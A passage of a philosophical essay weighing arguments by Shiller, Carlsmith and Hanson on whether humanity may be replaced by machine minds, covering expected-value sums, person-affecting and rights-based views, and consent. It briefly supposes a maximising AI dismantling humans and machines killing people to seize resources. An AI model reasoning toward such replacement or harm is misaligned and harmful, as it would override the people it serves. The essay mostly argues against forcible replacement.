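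The sum also lets a large enough benefit outweigh any odds, however small, so someone could always get the answer they wanted by imagining more machines. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. That would prevent the problem, but the cut-off is hard to justify, because it would count a chance of 1 in 9,999 in full and ignore a chance of 1 in 10,001. Plenty of people who study consciousness would also put the chance that some future machine has experiences well above 1 in 10,000, so even with the cut-off, their sums could still favour replacing people with machines.

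The comparison counts harm to people who already exist only as lost welfare. Giving that harm extra weight raises the number of machines needed to outweigh it, but enough machines can still outweigh any finite amount of harm. Ruling out that conclusion completely requires a different kind of moral view.

On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Machines that nobody builds don't miss anything, whereas the humans who made way for them would lose their lives or their hopes. That loss would count, but the happiness of possible machines would give nobody a reason to create them, so it couldn't be weighed against the loss. In its simplest form, however, the view also implies that a century of burning coal wrongs none of the future people who owe their existence to it. This is the nonidentity problem, from which Shiller began. The view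 also gives little reason to object to a slow decline in births, because children whom nobody conceives don't miss anything either. Scheffler's argument partly fills that gap by showing how living people could lose from the decline.

On a rights-based view, people may not kill or dispossess someone merely to create more happiness elsewhere. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the patient's organs, and the killing would hardly be easier to justify if it instead allowed five million new beings to exist. Some philosophers allow exceptions when the stakes are enormous, and on their version a large enough gain in happiness might justify replacing people by force. The rights-based view doesn't rule out a voluntary replacement that violates nobody's rights.

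The sum also treats the choice as all or nothing. Suppose instead that humans kept a millionth of the resources. They would displace a billion machine minds with a total welfare of at most 60 billion, while their own welfare would total 500 billion. Even someone who was certain that the machines felt everything, and who cared only about total welfare, would then keep the humans. On these figures, that person would replace the humans only if the resources they used could support more than about 8.3 billion machine minds. Shiller thinks they could, because humans need so much land and food. But anyone who relies on that reply has to hold that a world nearly full of happy machines should still replace its small human minority to increase the number of machines slightly.

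### Who may decide for everyone

Carlsmith points out that a powerful enough utilitarian would be as dangerous as the "paperclip maximiser", the AI in a thought experiment that turns everything into paperclips. Human bodies produce happiness inefficiently, so someone who wanted only to maximise happiness would have a reason to take them apart and use the matter to produce more of it. Most people also value respect for boundaries. They may think a neighbour wastes every evening watching bad television, but they have no right to break in and play Mozart instead.

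Carlsmith illustrates this with a group of people who love making paperclips. They obey the law, treat everyone kindly and fill their own garages with boxes of paperclips. Nobody would have grounds to use force against them. Suppose they are so productive that they honestly acquire most of the world's wealth, while everyone else still has a comfortable life and plenty of room. Most of the future's resources would then become paperclips. Carlsmith would consider that a catastrophic waste, but a very different wrong from murder. His example separates two fears about AI that people often treat as one: that machines will kill people and take what they own, and that peaceful machines will use the rest of the universe for something worthless.

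People may defend themselves against murder and theft, whoever commits them, but it is harder to say what they may do to stop peaceful competitors with strange tastes. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who fear AI treat it as an alien "other", even though human values will also change beyond recognition over the centuries. Carlsmith replies that some differences justify fear, such as a willingness to kill. He also thinks that if future humans came to care only about things that would horrify people today, even after careful reflection, that would be another reason for concern, not a reason to worry less about AI.

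Hanson points out that people are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix everyone's values in advance. But almost anyone is glad to have been created with the values they have, and even beings who loved causing pain would be glad to have theirs. So if machine successors approved of having been made, that would be very weak evidence that people had been right to make them.

The same respect for boundaries also protects machines. Carlsmith argues that if people one day share the world with AIs that have moral standing, it would be speciesist to deny them any influence just because they aren't human. Denying it because their values differ would be little better, since that reason would exclude many humans too. He would still allow people to stop AIs that murder or torture. Accepting that machine lives have value would therefore give people duties towards machines, perhaps including not creating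 them carelessly, but it wouldn't give the machines or their makers a right to remove humanity.

This leaves replacement by consent. Couples are free not to have children, and if all of them made that choice, humanity would end without force. But Shiller's own limits are stricter than his conclusion suggests. If 99 per cent of today's 8.3 billion people chose artificial offspring and the rest exercised their right to have natural ones, about 83 million people would still continue the species. Humanity would die out only if practically everyone agreed, generation after generation, or if somebody used the force that Shiller rules out.
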